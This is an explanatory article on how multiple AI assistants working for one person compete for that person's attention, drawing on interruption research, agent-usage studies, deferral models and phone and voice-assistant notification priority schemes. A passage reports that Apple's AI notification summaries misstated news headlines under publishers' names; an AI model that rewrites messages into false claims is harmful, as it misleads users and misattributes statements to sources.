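# How several AI assistants serving one user should share that person's attention

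## How several assistants come to compete for one person's attention

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as writing software, booking travel, watching a bank account or keeping a calendar. Early chatbots replied when someone typed to them. Newer systems work alone for minutes or hours and message the person when they need information or permission, or have something to report. One person may now have several running at once, often from different companies, and any of them can interrupt. The problem of deciding whose message gets through, and when, is only partly new. Designers of cockpits, hospital monitors and phone notifications have worked on versions of it for decades.

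An *assistant* is an AI system that works for the user and can message them without being asked; researchers often call it an agent. An *attention request* is any message that asks the user to notice, decide or answer something, such as a fraud alert, a question about a missing detail, or unsolicited advice. The *arbiter* decides which attention requests reach the user, when, and in what form. It can be a program that holds messages back, a fixed rule such as a phone's do-not-disturb setting, or a person. If nobody has set one up, the user is the arbiter and has to read each request to find out whether it could have waited.

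### Four assistants and one writer

Suppose a person is writing a document one afternoon when four messages appear within a minute. A coding assistant working on an online checkout needs the person to decide whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. A travel assistant has found a cheap fare for a flight this evening, which the airline will hold for 20 minutes. A banking assistant has noticed a card payment that looks like fraud. A calendar assistant advises leaving in 15 minutes to reach a meeting across town. The travel assistant asks to move that meeting because the flight leaves too soon after it.

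The simplest difficulty is that requests arrive together and the writer can deal with only one at a time. This would be a conflict even if everybody agreed on the right order, because somebody has to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that isolates this difficulty. Two agents in Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work, have paused to ask the same person a question. The agent building a daily sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the agent building a checkout has the coupon question. Neither question is an emergency and the answers do not affect each other, but neither task can continue until the person answers its question.

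The assistants can also disagree about which request is most urgent. Each of the four has a reasonable case for going first, but ranking them requires a common scale, which the assistants don't have. The calendar assistant has the nearest deadline, followed by the travel assistant. The banking assistant has no deadline, but a thief with a working card number may do more damage in 20 minutes than the user would save on the fare. Sorting by deadline would put the fraud alert behind the flight. The coding question seems the easiest to postpone, unless the coding assistant has run out of other work and the user could answer in five seconds.

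Assistants can also give contradictory advice. The calendar assistant advises going to the meeting, and the travel assistant advises moving it. Better sorting does not help, because the writer who reads both messages in the ideal order still has two incompatible recommendations. The right choice depends on facts such as how much the fare saves, who else is coming to the meeting, and whether a later flight exists. The choice also affects which messages should be delivered. If the writer moves the meeting, the reminder to leave becomes pointless, but a system that only sorts messages would still deliver it at a quarter past two.

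These conflicts can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix the others. Holding a message for ten minutes relieves a pile-up but doesn't resolve a contradiction, and it can do harm if the message is the fraud alert.

### Why a common user does not remove the conflict

Most of this competition might be expected to go away because all four assistants work for the same person. Assistants that work for different people would seem to be the harder case. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated that case in four environments, where the agents of several users had to share something such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user delegated to a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some of that loss presumably came from agents pushing for their own users, and assistants with a single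 user have no such reason to push.

The assistants still lack information about one another. The travel assistant has the fare, the deadline and the writer's seat preference, but it has no information about the fraud alert that went out 30 seconds earlier or the writer being about to leave the building. Given what it has, interrupting now is correct. The banking assistant and the other two can each reach the same conclusion just as reasonably, and the writer then gets four interruptions in about a minute.

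Wang and colleagues give a stronger, mathematical version of this point. In their model, a central controller makes every decision for all the agents and tries to keep the total cost of the tasks low, so the agents don't compete. The human is only available some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Even so, Wang and colleagues prove that no policy based on each task's state in isolation is optimal. Which question should come first depends on all the questions waiting, because answering one delays the rest. A ranking of the assistants' reported urgency could therefore be wrong even if every report were honest and accurate. The theorem concerns the exact optimum in a simplified setting, and doesn't establish how much worse a cruder ranking would do in practice.

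The same dependence affects whether an assistant should ask at all. Only the user can answer some questions, but an assistant could answer others with some effort by searching old emails, previous orders or a project's test files. Asking the user is often easier for that one task. But if the coding assistant asks the writer something it could have found by searching, it may delay the travel assistant, which needs an answer only the writer can give before a fare expires. The coding assistant can't see the delay it causes.

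To settle this competition among themselves, the assistants would need to treat each other as colleagues, which current systems do poorly. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as efficient when they can use another agent like a tool, with a defined input and output. They have trouble when the other agents are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Four assistants from four companies, none of which outranks the others, fit that description fairly well. A shared goal does not seem to be enough to solve the problem. Paliskara and colleagues note that the coordination failures in earlier research occurred largely in settings where the agents were pursuing the same objective.

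The requests often appear in different places. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, describes someone with a Claude Code prompt in a terminal, a ChatGPT action in a browser tab and a question from the code editor Cursor in a window closed an hour ago. Fortin writes for a company that sells a tool for collecting such requests, and so has a commercial interest in the point, but the observation is easy to check. An assistant cannot defer to a more urgent request that it cannot see. The person may also miss a question, leaving the task idle until somebody finds the question.

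Assistants also tend to know little about the user's state when they ask for attention. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, makes this argument in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), drawing on an older paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and others about what automation needs in order to be a "team player". Among other things, it must model what the other people involved believe and do, and work out their current state and intentions by observing them. An assistant that can't do this cannot judge when to speak up, even if it judges its own task perfectly. The writer in the example may be halfway through a difficult paragraph or staring out of the window. An interruption would be more disruptive in the first case, but none of the four assistants can tell which it is.

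### How common the problem is

The most detailed evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the workforce at a company that makes AI assistants. According to a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output for particular jobs, staff surveys, Slack and calendar data, and hiring scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees to help interpret the numbers.

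By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and steer themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1. The researchers added up the time of all interactive sessions, including subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a job), and left out waits longer than 30 minutes. They estimated employee hours by multiplying headcount by a 40-hour week, which Hochstein calls naive for this company. If employees worked longer hours, the ratio would be somewhat lower.

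A six-to-one ratio works out to 240 agent hours per employee per week. A week has 168 hours, so on average the agents must have been running in parallel. But the typical employee did not necessarily have six assistants asking questions, because a subagent generally reports to the agent that started it, and its hours count towards the ratio whether or not a person ever hears from it.

The figure for waiting is more relevant to attention. In Claude sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article about the study whose title quotes an employee. This is good evidence that people were the slow part of the process, but weaker evidence of harm. Almost nothing may be lost when an agent sits idle, and Hochstein points out that the study never discusses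 whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. How much a delay matters depends on the task. The coding assistant in the example could wait an hour with little lost, while the travel assistant could not.

Employees could not have kept up by reading faster, either. The researchers estimated how long it would take to read everything a person's agents wrote in a week, assuming three-quarters of a word per token (the unit of text a model produces) and 250 words a minute. The estimate was 12 hours for marketing and communications staff, 26 for legal, policy and trust staff, and 424 for engineering and research staff, which is about two and a half times the number of hours in a week. Nobody reads all of that, so some selection already happens, whether or not anyone designed it.

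One engineer's complaint in the interviews illustrates the dispute over urgency. The engineer compared the agents to small children who raise the alarm in the same voice whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Some requests also went to the wrong person. Fortin retells the case of an employee whose name stayed on a months-old document about company merchandise. Agents kept sending that person requests for T-shirts and mugs long after someone else had taken over the job.

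Employees responded by building things to manage the agents, which the study calls meta-work. It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, making dashboards to monitor them and documenting how the work should go. One engineer set up an agent to triage other agents' requests, in effect an arbiter. Based on an automatic classifier's labels for a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, meta-work made up 10% of an average employee's interactive sessions in fall 2025 and 22% the following spring, when it was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. These are shares of sessions with Claude, not of working time. Some meta-work also prevents requests for attention. Fortin reports that the company's standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 within a year, and each one may settle a question before an agent has to ask it.

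Anthropic is a very unusual employer. Its staff build Claude, and one of them described constant pressure to move fast and use it for everything. The company has published aggregate figures without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. They may be right, but a study of one company cannot establish that.

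*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison between such a company and other Codex users. It covers three groups: people on personal plans, people on business plans outside OpenAI, and OpenAI's own workers. Codex lets a user open several threads and give each one a task. For the week before June 11, 2026, the study measured the highest number of agents each user had working at once. It counted two agents as simultaneous only if their turns (stretches of work in response to a user's message) ran in different threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

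Most users outside OpenAI did not run agents side by side. In that week, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organizational users never had two turns running at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7% never had two running at once, and 28.6% had five or more at some point. The median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for only 2.5 hours in total on June 11, while someone at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours' worth on an average day.

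Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those on personal plans and 17.3% of those on business plans had used Codex. Together, the two sets of figures imply that people who ran Codex agents in parallel that week made up well under 1% of individual users and at most about 6% of organizational users.

Those shares have probably grown. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues attribute much of the gap between OpenAI and other organizations to circumstances that could change, such as unlimited internal use, training and easy access to the relevant files. Fourteen developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) most often ran three sessions at a time, and they described missing the moment when an agent needed them.

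The Codex count can overstate competition for attention, though, because two agents may run in parallel all afternoon without ever needing the user at the same moment. It can also understate the competition, since it covers only one product. The writer with a coding assistant, a travel assistant, a banking assistant and a calendar assistant would be counted as running one agent if the coding assistant were Codex.

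## What an interruption costs and when it costs least

Suppose only one of the four messages reaches the writer, in the middle of a difficult paragraph. Reading it may take ten seconds, but the interruption usually lasts longer, because the writer has to stop writing, deal with the message, and then remember what the paragraph was going to say. How disruptive this is depends on what the message requires and when it arrives.

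### Leaving a task and coming back to it

When the message appears, the writer has a plan for the next few sentences. In Altmann and Trafton's (2002) goal-activation model, each goal has a level of activation in memory, which fades with time while the goal is suspended. To resume, the writer has to reactivate the plan. Cues on the screen can help, such as a half-finished sentence with the cursor at the end.

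If that is right, longer interruptions should make resuming slower. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people for either 6 or 18 seconds while they worked on the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving discs, and found that they resumed more slowly after the 18-second interruption. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found a similar pattern for interruptions of up to a minute, and that more demanding interruptions also made resuming slower. They attribute this to people rehearsing the suspended goal when the interrupting task is easy enough to let them. So the coupon question, which takes some thought, may slow the writer's return to work more than an equally long message that takes none.

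In a separate series of experiments with the same kind of puzzle, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) gave participants a moment to prepare before the interrupting task began. Participants then resumed the puzzle faster, but the advantage was smaller if the visual cues had changed when they returned. An assistant might therefore do better to announce a message before asking for an answer, and to leave the user's document unchanged in the meantime. The puzzles and interruptions were short, though, so the measured delays don't apply directly to an afternoon of writing.

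Sometimes people never return to the interrupted task. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's preflight checklist in Detroit with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear. The crew did not resume the checklist, took off without setting the flaps properly, mistook the resulting emergency for windshear, and crashed. The controller may have had good reason to call, but the crew had nothing to bring them back to the checklist afterwards.

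### Faster work and more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured the cost in a simulated office. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager just back from vacation and answered three batches of 12 emails. They answered one batch without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" contacted them by phone or instant message about every two minutes, with questions about human resources in one batch and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees. The researchers subtracted the time spent on the interruptions from the total time.

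Participants finished the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting. A batch took 22.77 minutes on average without interruptions, 20.31 minutes with related ones and 20.60 with unrelated ones. People made no more errors and were no less polite, although they wrote slightly shorter messages. But their average stress, on a 20-point scale, rose from 6.9 without interruptions to 9.5 with related ones and 9.1 with unrelated ones, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Effort and time pressure also rose.

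The researchers interpret this as people speeding up to make up for the time they expect to lose. The experiment did not separately time the moment right after each interruption, so faster work later on may have hidden a delay there. Each batch also lasted only about 20 minutes, which is too short to tell whether people would adapt or wear out over a working day. Evaluating assistants only by counting finished tasks would miss cases where a user's output looks fine but the user is having a much harder time.

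### What the "23 minutes" measured

Popular articles often give a far higher figure, 23 minutes to regain focus after each interruption. UC Irvine's *Forbes* notice, a short item on the university's website, puts it at over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus" and credits Gloria Mark, the first author of the email experiment. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) describes a search for the source, which turned up many websites repeating the claim and led back to the email experiment. That paper does not report this finding. The nearest number in it is 22.77 minutes, the time people took to answer the emails when nobody interrupted them.

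The figure appears in an interview that Mark gave to Gallup about a different project, in which researchers shadowed 36 managers, analysts, developers and other staff for three days and timed everything they did. Asked how long it takes to get back to work after an interruption, Mark said that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. That average is the time people spent away from the task, including time spent working on other things, usually about two, before they returned. The researchers did not measure when people's concentration recovered.

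*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports similar numbers for 24 workers at an outsourcing company. They resumed 77.2% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so some long absences probably pulled the average up, and the typical gap may have been much shorter. The data also include self-interruptions, which were slightly more common than interruptions by others.

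An arbiter that counted every message as 23 minutes lost would hold back almost everything. The field data better support the worry that a person who leaves a task for one message may take up two other things before coming back.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

Even without a good estimate of how disruptive an interruption is, a designer has to decide how messages reach the user. McFarlane distinguishes four methods, with the example of an operator steering a drone while eight software agents watch for events that could affect its mission. With *immediate* interruption, an agent breaks in and the operator has to deal with it. With *negotiated* interruption, an agent announces that it has a message and the operator decides when, or whether, to look. With *mediated* interruption, an arbiter, such as a program on a handheld device, decides when the agents may interrupt. With *scheduled*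 interruption, they may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane compared the methods by having 36 people play a video game. Diplomats jumped from a building, and the player had to move stretcher-bearers so that each diplomat bounced three times and landed safely. Fifty-nine diplomats jumped in each four-and-a-half-minute trial. The interruptions were small puzzles, 80 per trial, in which the player matched colored shapes. Each puzzle covered the game, which kept running behind it.

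Under immediate interruption, each puzzle appeared as soon as it was due. Under negotiated interruption, it flashed for 150 milliseconds, and the player pressed a key to open it when ready. Under mediated interruption, a program counted the diplomats on the screen and held puzzles back until there were few diplomats or too many puzzles had piled up. Under scheduled interruption, any waiting puzzles were released every 25 seconds.

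| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Answering puzzles promptly | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Answering all the puzzles | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Answering puzzles correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Switching tasks least often | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the participants | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

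McFarlane concluded that negotiation works best overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in promptness matter. However, people who can put off a request sometimes never get to it. Seventeen participants liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last.

Under mediation, the program was designed to show the puzzles at quiet moments, but players did not save significantly more diplomats than when the puzzles appeared immediately. An arbiter that uses a crude measure of how busy someone is may therefore gain very little.

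These rankings may not all carry over to the writer. The diplomats kept falling while people solved puzzles, which probably made clearing a scheduled batch unusually disruptive, whereas a document doesn't change while its author answers a message. The puzzles were also all equally important and came from one queue. With four assistants, negotiation would mean announcements from four sources. Each announcement would itself be a small interruption, and the user would again have to decide among them.

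Negotiation's advantage seems to come partly from letting people choose a lull. Participants saved more diplomats with the method they felt had interrupted them at the easiest points in the game. Workers in the 2005 field study by Mark and colleagues likewise complained about interruptions that broke their train of thought, especially when they were not at a natural stopping point. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai et al., 2026) summarizes research on notification timing as having identified natural breakpoints where interruptions disrupt people least. In the early controlled studies, researchers chose those moments by hand, which left open whether software could find them.

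### Weighing delay against interruption

Waiting for a break makes sense only if the message can wait. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) describes systems that compare the expected cost of interrupting the user now with the expected cost of delaying the message, and interrupt if delay would cost more. Researchers can put both costs in dollars by asking people what they would pay to avoid an alert while busy, or to avoid a longer delay in seeing a certain kind of message. Software can then estimate the cost of interrupting from signs such as the program in use, the user's calendar and conversation in the room.

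To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose interrupting the writer costs 10 units now and would cost 3 at a break expected in 8 minutes. The coding assistant's coupon question loses 0.5 units for every minute it waits. Holding it until the break costs 4 units for the delay and 3 for the interruption, a total of 7, which is less than 10, so it should wait. The fraud alert loses 2 units a minute, so holding it would cost 16 plus 3, or 19, and the banking assistant should interrupt at once. Waiting and interrupting are equally good when a message loses 7/8 of a unit per minute, because waiting saves 7 units on the interruption and takes 8 minutes.

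In practice, nobody knows exactly when the break will come. The writer might finish the paragraph in two minutes or forty. Bounded deferral is meant for this uncertainty. The system holds the message until the user is free, but interrupts anyway if a time limit runs out first. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) presents it as a way to reduce disruption in return for a delay with a known maximum.

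Achlioptas and Horvitz derive the best limit. Let c be the extra cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the value lost if the user sees the message after a delay t, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy at that time. The expected cost of setting the limit at t is

W(t) = (c + f(t)) · g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) · (−g′(s)) ds

The part before the integral covers the case where the user stays busy up to the limit and bears both costs. The integral covers the case where the user becomes free at some earlier time s and bears only the cost of the delay. If a busy user has the same chance of becoming free in every minute, then g(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that happens. The slope of the cost is then

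W′(t) = e^(−λt) · (f′(t) − λc)

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the message loses value more slowly than λc, where λ is the rate at which breaks arrive and c is the amount saved by waiting for one. For the writer, c is 7 units, and if breaks arrive at random after 8 minutes on average, λc is again 7/8 of a unit per minute.

A message that loses value at a steady rate should therefore either interrupt immediately or wait for the break, however long that takes. A cautious designer might still limit the wait in case the estimates are wrong. A limit is more useful when the loss speeds up. The travel assistant's fare message, for example, loses little value in the first 15 minutes and most of it as the airline's 20-minute hold runs out. For S-shaped losses like this, the rule is to wait until the rate of loss first rises to λc and then interrupt, unless waiting indefinitely has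 a lower expected cost.

How much this helps depends on how soon busy people become free. Achlioptas and Horvitz examined logs of 4,803 busy spells from 113 people at Microsoft over three business days. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. A message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one, so the average wait would be longer, about 53 seconds by a standard calculation from the published mean and standard deviation.

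That is a very small delay for most messages. But people had set their own rules for when the software counted them as busy, based on the program in use and whether the software could detect a conversation. A writer who switches from the document to a web page to check a date might count as free while still holding the paragraph in mind. In an earlier study, two people watched videos of themselves at work and labeled how disruptive an interruption would have been at each moment. Highly disruptive periods lasted 21 seconds on average for one, a program manager, and 202 seconds for the other, a software developer.

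### When requests share an interruption

The coding assistant and the banking assistant have each made a decision that is correct alone, but the two decisions together are wrong. Once the fraud alert has interrupted the writer mid-paragraph, answering the coupon question as well might add only 1 unit, instead of the 10 it would have cost by itself or the 7 it would cost at the break. Delivering both now would then cost 11 units, compared with 17 for sending the alert now and the question at the break, and 24 for holding both until the break. The coding assistant cannot work this out unless it learns about the alert.

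The same thing can happen without an urgent message. Suppose a second coding assistant wants to know which time zone a sales report should use, and its question also loses 0.5 units a minute. Each question alone should wait, but together they lose a full unit every minute. Holding both costs 12 units, 8 for the delay and 4 for the shared interruption, while delivering both now costs 11. The difference is small and the numbers are made up, but in general the arbiter should compare the cost of interrupting with the combined losses of everything waiting. No single assistant has that total, so none can settle the timing alone.

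Assistants that all learned to wait for a break would create another problem. In the interview with Gallup, Mark said that people in cubicles could hear when a colleague reached a stopping point, and then everyone rushed over, one after another. The 2005 study by Mark and colleagues has figures that fit this description. People who sat beside their teammates worked for almost 12 minutes at a stretch, compared with about 10 for those who sat apart. But interruptions ended 63% of the stretches in the first group and 49% in the second. Four assistants that detect the same pause in the writer's typing could easily do the same and use up the whole break.

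*Batching*, or delivering several held requests together, avoids a series of separate interruptions, but each added question is unlikely to add only 1 unit, because a longer and more demanding interruption makes the paragraph harder to resume. People may also find it difficult to stop halfway through a batch. McFarlane informally observed that some players felt responsible for a puzzle once they had seen it, and kept going until the queue was empty even though the negotiated method let them return to the game. This suggests that attaching ten questions to a fraud alert could turn a short interruption into a long one. Batching can also delay urgent messages, so a system needs a way to exempt them, such as a priority level.

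### Leaving a request where the user can find it

An assistant can also leave a request in view without demanding a response. *Calm Agent*, a position paper by Jin, Fu and colleagues (November 2026), argues for this approach. They built a desktop prototype, Orvlet, which shows that such a display can be built, but they have not run a user study to test whether it saves attention.

Their design gives the user three ways to deal with a running task: *delegate* (state or change a goal in words), *adjust* (use a control, such as a pause button) and *check* (look at how the task is going). Each task has a small label at the edge of the screen, and the label turns half-transparent after three seconds if nothing needs attention. When the assistant lacks information, its question also appears at the edge of the screen. The cursor stays in the user's document, and the question remains until the user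 reads or dismisses it.

This seems close to ideal for the coupon question, because the writer would see the question on reaching the end of the paragraph, and no software would have to guess when that was. The risk is that the writer doesn't look. Jin and colleagues accept that urgent decisions need a stronger signal, and they leave open how to coordinate several tasks at once. Grouping requests may delay an urgent one, while highlighting one task makes the others easy to overlook. They also caution against inferring too much from an ignored notification, since the user may not want fewer of them.

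A quiet display also leaves the user to check it. Pu and colleagues studied this during what they call micro-waits, the minute or so when an agent is working and the user has too little time to start anything else properly. In their interviews with 12 people who use agents daily, those who watched the agent felt they were wasting time, and those who switched to something else found their attention scattered. An agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so someone who switches has to keep track of both the agent and the new activity. One participant in their later experiment described their vigilance as being "everywhere". The possibility of an interruption can therefore distract the user before any message arrives.

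For that experiment, the researchers built Sidecar, a side chat that shows short notes about a working agent's decisions and possible next steps. Sixteen people made web tools or video clips with and without it. They waited for the agent 119 times, for a median of a little over a minute. They spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Their median rating of how fragmented their attention felt fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale when they used Sidecar.

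However, mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. The researchers had abandoned an earlier version, in which whole cards appeared and vanished, because it grabbed too much attention. Even the quieter notes gave people more to think about, and one participant described following up one suggestion and then seeing another arrive. Sidecar was designed to engage people with the agent's work, so a display showing only unanswered questions might be less demanding.

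The sessions were short, the participants all came from one large technology company, and each did two assigned tasks, one at a time. Four participants said they normally run several agents at once. For that situation, Pu and colleagues suggest a display covering all the agents that brings forward the runs that most need attention, or one that encourages the user to concentrate on one or two runs.

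## Priority levels on phones, voice devices and in cars

A system that holds messages back needs a way to let the fraud alert through. Most systems give each message a *priority level*, a class of urgency that determines whether a device may deliver it with a sound, silently or later. Phones, smart speakers and cars all use priority levels, but different people set them. On a phone, the sender usually sets the initial level. On a smart speaker, the manufacturer has ranked the kinds of sound in advance. For cars, there is a standard procedure in which a panel of experts rates each message.

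### The fraud alert on an iPhone

Suppose the banking assistant sends its alert to the writer's iPhone. Apple defines four interruption levels for notifications that are not personal communication. *Passive* is for information to read at leisure, such as a restaurant recommendation. *Active*, the default, is for news people may want as it happens, such as a sports score. *Time Sensitive* is for matters that directly affect the user and need immediate attention, such as a security problem with an account. *Critical* is for urgent health and safety matters, and Apple expects it to be extremely rare. The priority of messages from other people depends on the sender.

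By these definitions the fraud alert is Time Sensitive, but whether it interrupts also depends on the user's settings. The user may have turned on a *Focus*, a mode such as Work that lets only chosen people and apps interrupt, or a scheduled summary, which collects notifications for later. In a 2021 developer session transcribed by Nonstrict, Apple explained that Time Sensitive notifications can break through these controls only if the user allows it. A writer who has refused that permission would find the fraud alert later, along with the restaurant recommendations.

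The four levels were still in use in mid-2026, when Marigold, a marketing software company, documented their requirements. An app needs an entitlement, a permission built into the app, to send Time Sensitive notifications. Critical notifications make a sound even when the user has silenced the phone, so Apple has to approve the entitlement for them. Apple would probably not approve any of the writer's four assistants.

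An entitlement covers the whole app, but the sender picks the level of each message. OneSignal, which delivers notifications for other companies, lets them choose the level from a menu or set it in code, and attach a relevance score between 0 and 1. If the travel assistant gives its fare message 0.9 and the banking assistant gives its alert 0.7, the scores are a poor guide to which the writer should see first, because each company has scored only its own messages.

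### The fraud alert on an Android phone

Android gives the user more control over each kind of message. Since Android 8.0, an app must assign every notification to a *channel*, such as one for withdrawals and another for deposits, and each channel has an importance level. Android Developers, Google's documentation site, lists four levels. An urgent notification makes a sound and briefly appears in a floating window over whatever the user is doing. A high one only makes a sound, a medium one is silent, and a low one is silent and also stays out of the status bar. All of them remain in the notification drawer for the user to read later.

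The banking assistant could therefore have an urgent channel for suspected fraud and a low one for monthly statements. According to Android Developers' *Create and manage notification channels*, the app sets the importance when it creates the channel, and afterwards only the user can change the channel's behavior settings. This prevents an app from gradually making its advertisements louder, but it also makes the levels coarse. If the coding assistant puts all its questions in one channel, a question about a button's color arrives the same way as a question about deleting customer records.

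Do Not Disturb applies on top of the channel settings. Its strictest setting blocks every sound and vibration, including alarms. In a milder setting, the user chooses which categories, callers or individual channels may get through, so the writer could silence everything from the bank except alerts about suspected fraud. Silenced notifications normally still appear on the screen.

Android 15 added a cooldown that makes repetitive notifications quieter and less conspicuous for up to two minutes when they arrive in quick succession. Critical notifications that need sound or vibration are exempt, and users can turn the feature off. Android 16, the newest version whose changes the site listed in August 2026, groups an app's notifications even if the developer has not done so. This grouping helps much less when ten assistants send one message each than when one assistant sends ten, because the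 messages stay in ten separate places.

### When software chooses or rewrites the notifications

Apple has since let software help decide which notifications are urgent. In 2024 it introduced a Focus called Reduce Interruptions, which uses Apple's AI features to let through notifications that may need immediate attention. In 2025 it added Priority Notifications, which shows the notifications that seem most important in a separate area of the lock screen. Software that processes the text of a message can, in principle, detect that a supposedly urgent notification is an advertisement. It can also misclassify a message, and the user may never learn which one it passed over.

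Apple's AI summaries, which condense several notifications from an app into a line or two, have misreported the news. In December 2024 a summary of BBC News alerts stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had never reported it. Another summary, of alerts from *The New York Times*, announced the arrest of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for it.

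The BBC complained because the false headline appeared under its name. Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. In January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and began showing other apps' summaries in italics. It later brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

The italics show that the wording is not the sender's, but the user still has to open the original to check whether the summary is accurate. Small changes in wording would matter just as much for the writer's assistants, because "Possible fraud, please confirm" and "fraud confirmed" call for different responses. An arbiter that shortens requests should probably copy the amount, the deadline and the question word for word.

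The evidence for batching is better than the evidence for summaries. In a 2019 field experiment, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches, or not at all. Those who got batches three times a day reported being more attentive, more productive, in a better mood and less stressed than those who got notifications as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something. This suggests that people benefit from knowing when notifications will come.

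Participants reported these effects themselves in daily surveys, and people who know their notifications are arriving in a new way may expect to feel better. The schedule suits social media and newsletters better than assistants with deadlines, because a message that just misses one of the three daily deliveries waits hours for the next one.

### Which sound comes first on an Alexa device

Listeners cannot follow four voices at once the way they can see four messages on a phone. Amazon's *About the Alexa Voice Service (AVS) Interaction Model* describes how a device with Alexa, the company's voice assistant, sorts competing sounds into three channels. *Dialog* is active while the user or Alexa is speaking, *Alerts* while a timer or alarm is sounding, and *Content* while music or other media is playing. Only one channel can be in the foreground at a time, and the channels take priority in the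 order listed. The device pauses or quiets background media and restores it when the other sounds stop.

Suppose someone sets a timer and then asks for the weather. If the timer runs out during the forecast, Alexa keeps speaking and the timer makes only a short sound, which Amazon says should repeat every ten seconds. When the forecast ends, the full alarm moves to the foreground and sounds until the user stops it or an hour passes. If music had been playing instead of the forecast, the full alarm would have moved to the foreground immediately.

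Amazon also specifies what happens to whatever was interrupted. An audiobook resumes after the user interrupts it to ask the time, but an interrupted weather forecast does not. If Alexa mistakenly detects its name and wakes up, the book therefore pauses only briefly, while the forecast ends and the user has to ask for it again.

Amazon ranks the user's own input first, followed by Alexa's answers, alerts, notifications and finally music. A new notification plays a sound straight away but does not pause anything. This ranking works well for a kitchen timer and a song, but less well for the writer, because a fraud warning would presumably arrive as a notification, while a reminder to leave for a meeting counts as an alert. The reminder would sound in full and the fraud warning would get only a chime, regardless of which mattered more. Amazon no longer makes these developer tools generally available,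 but they remain a clear example of an arbiter that applies a fixed rule without assessing the message.

Devices need a further rule for two sounds in the same channel. Amazon's *AVS Device SDK Interaction Model* describes an extension that lets a device keep more than one activity in a channel and switch only between those chosen in advance.

Newer voice agents can use the priority level to choose when to speak in a conversation. The agent from protoLabsAI, a small open-source project, delivers critical results immediately, interrupting the user if necessary. It holds time-sensitive results until the user has been silent for 600 milliseconds. This is a simple form of deferral, but it can still interrupt people, who often pause for longer than that in the middle of a thought.

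### Several voice agents on one device

In September 2020, Amazon and its partners released a guide for devices that host voice agents from different companies. Amazon's *Voice Interoperability Initiative Welcomes Facebook, Garmin and Xiaomi* (2020) presents customer choice as its central principle. Each agent has its own wake word (the name that activates it), and the device listens for all of these words.

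Amazon defines *agent arbitration* as "the process of determining which voice agent will participate in an interaction." The user usually does this by saying a wake word. If the user presses a button instead, the manufacturer can designate the agent that answers or let the user choose one, according to Amazon's *Customer Choice and Agent Invocation*. Amazon's definitions also allow for a service that selects an agent after weighing all the relevant factors.

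Amazon's *Baseline Guidance Summary* adds rules to stop agents from interfering with each other. While one agent is receiving a spoken request, the others must not respond to their names, so a person can ask the first agent about the second without waking it. An agent must not be able to wake another by speaking its name, but the user can interrupt any agent by calling a different one.

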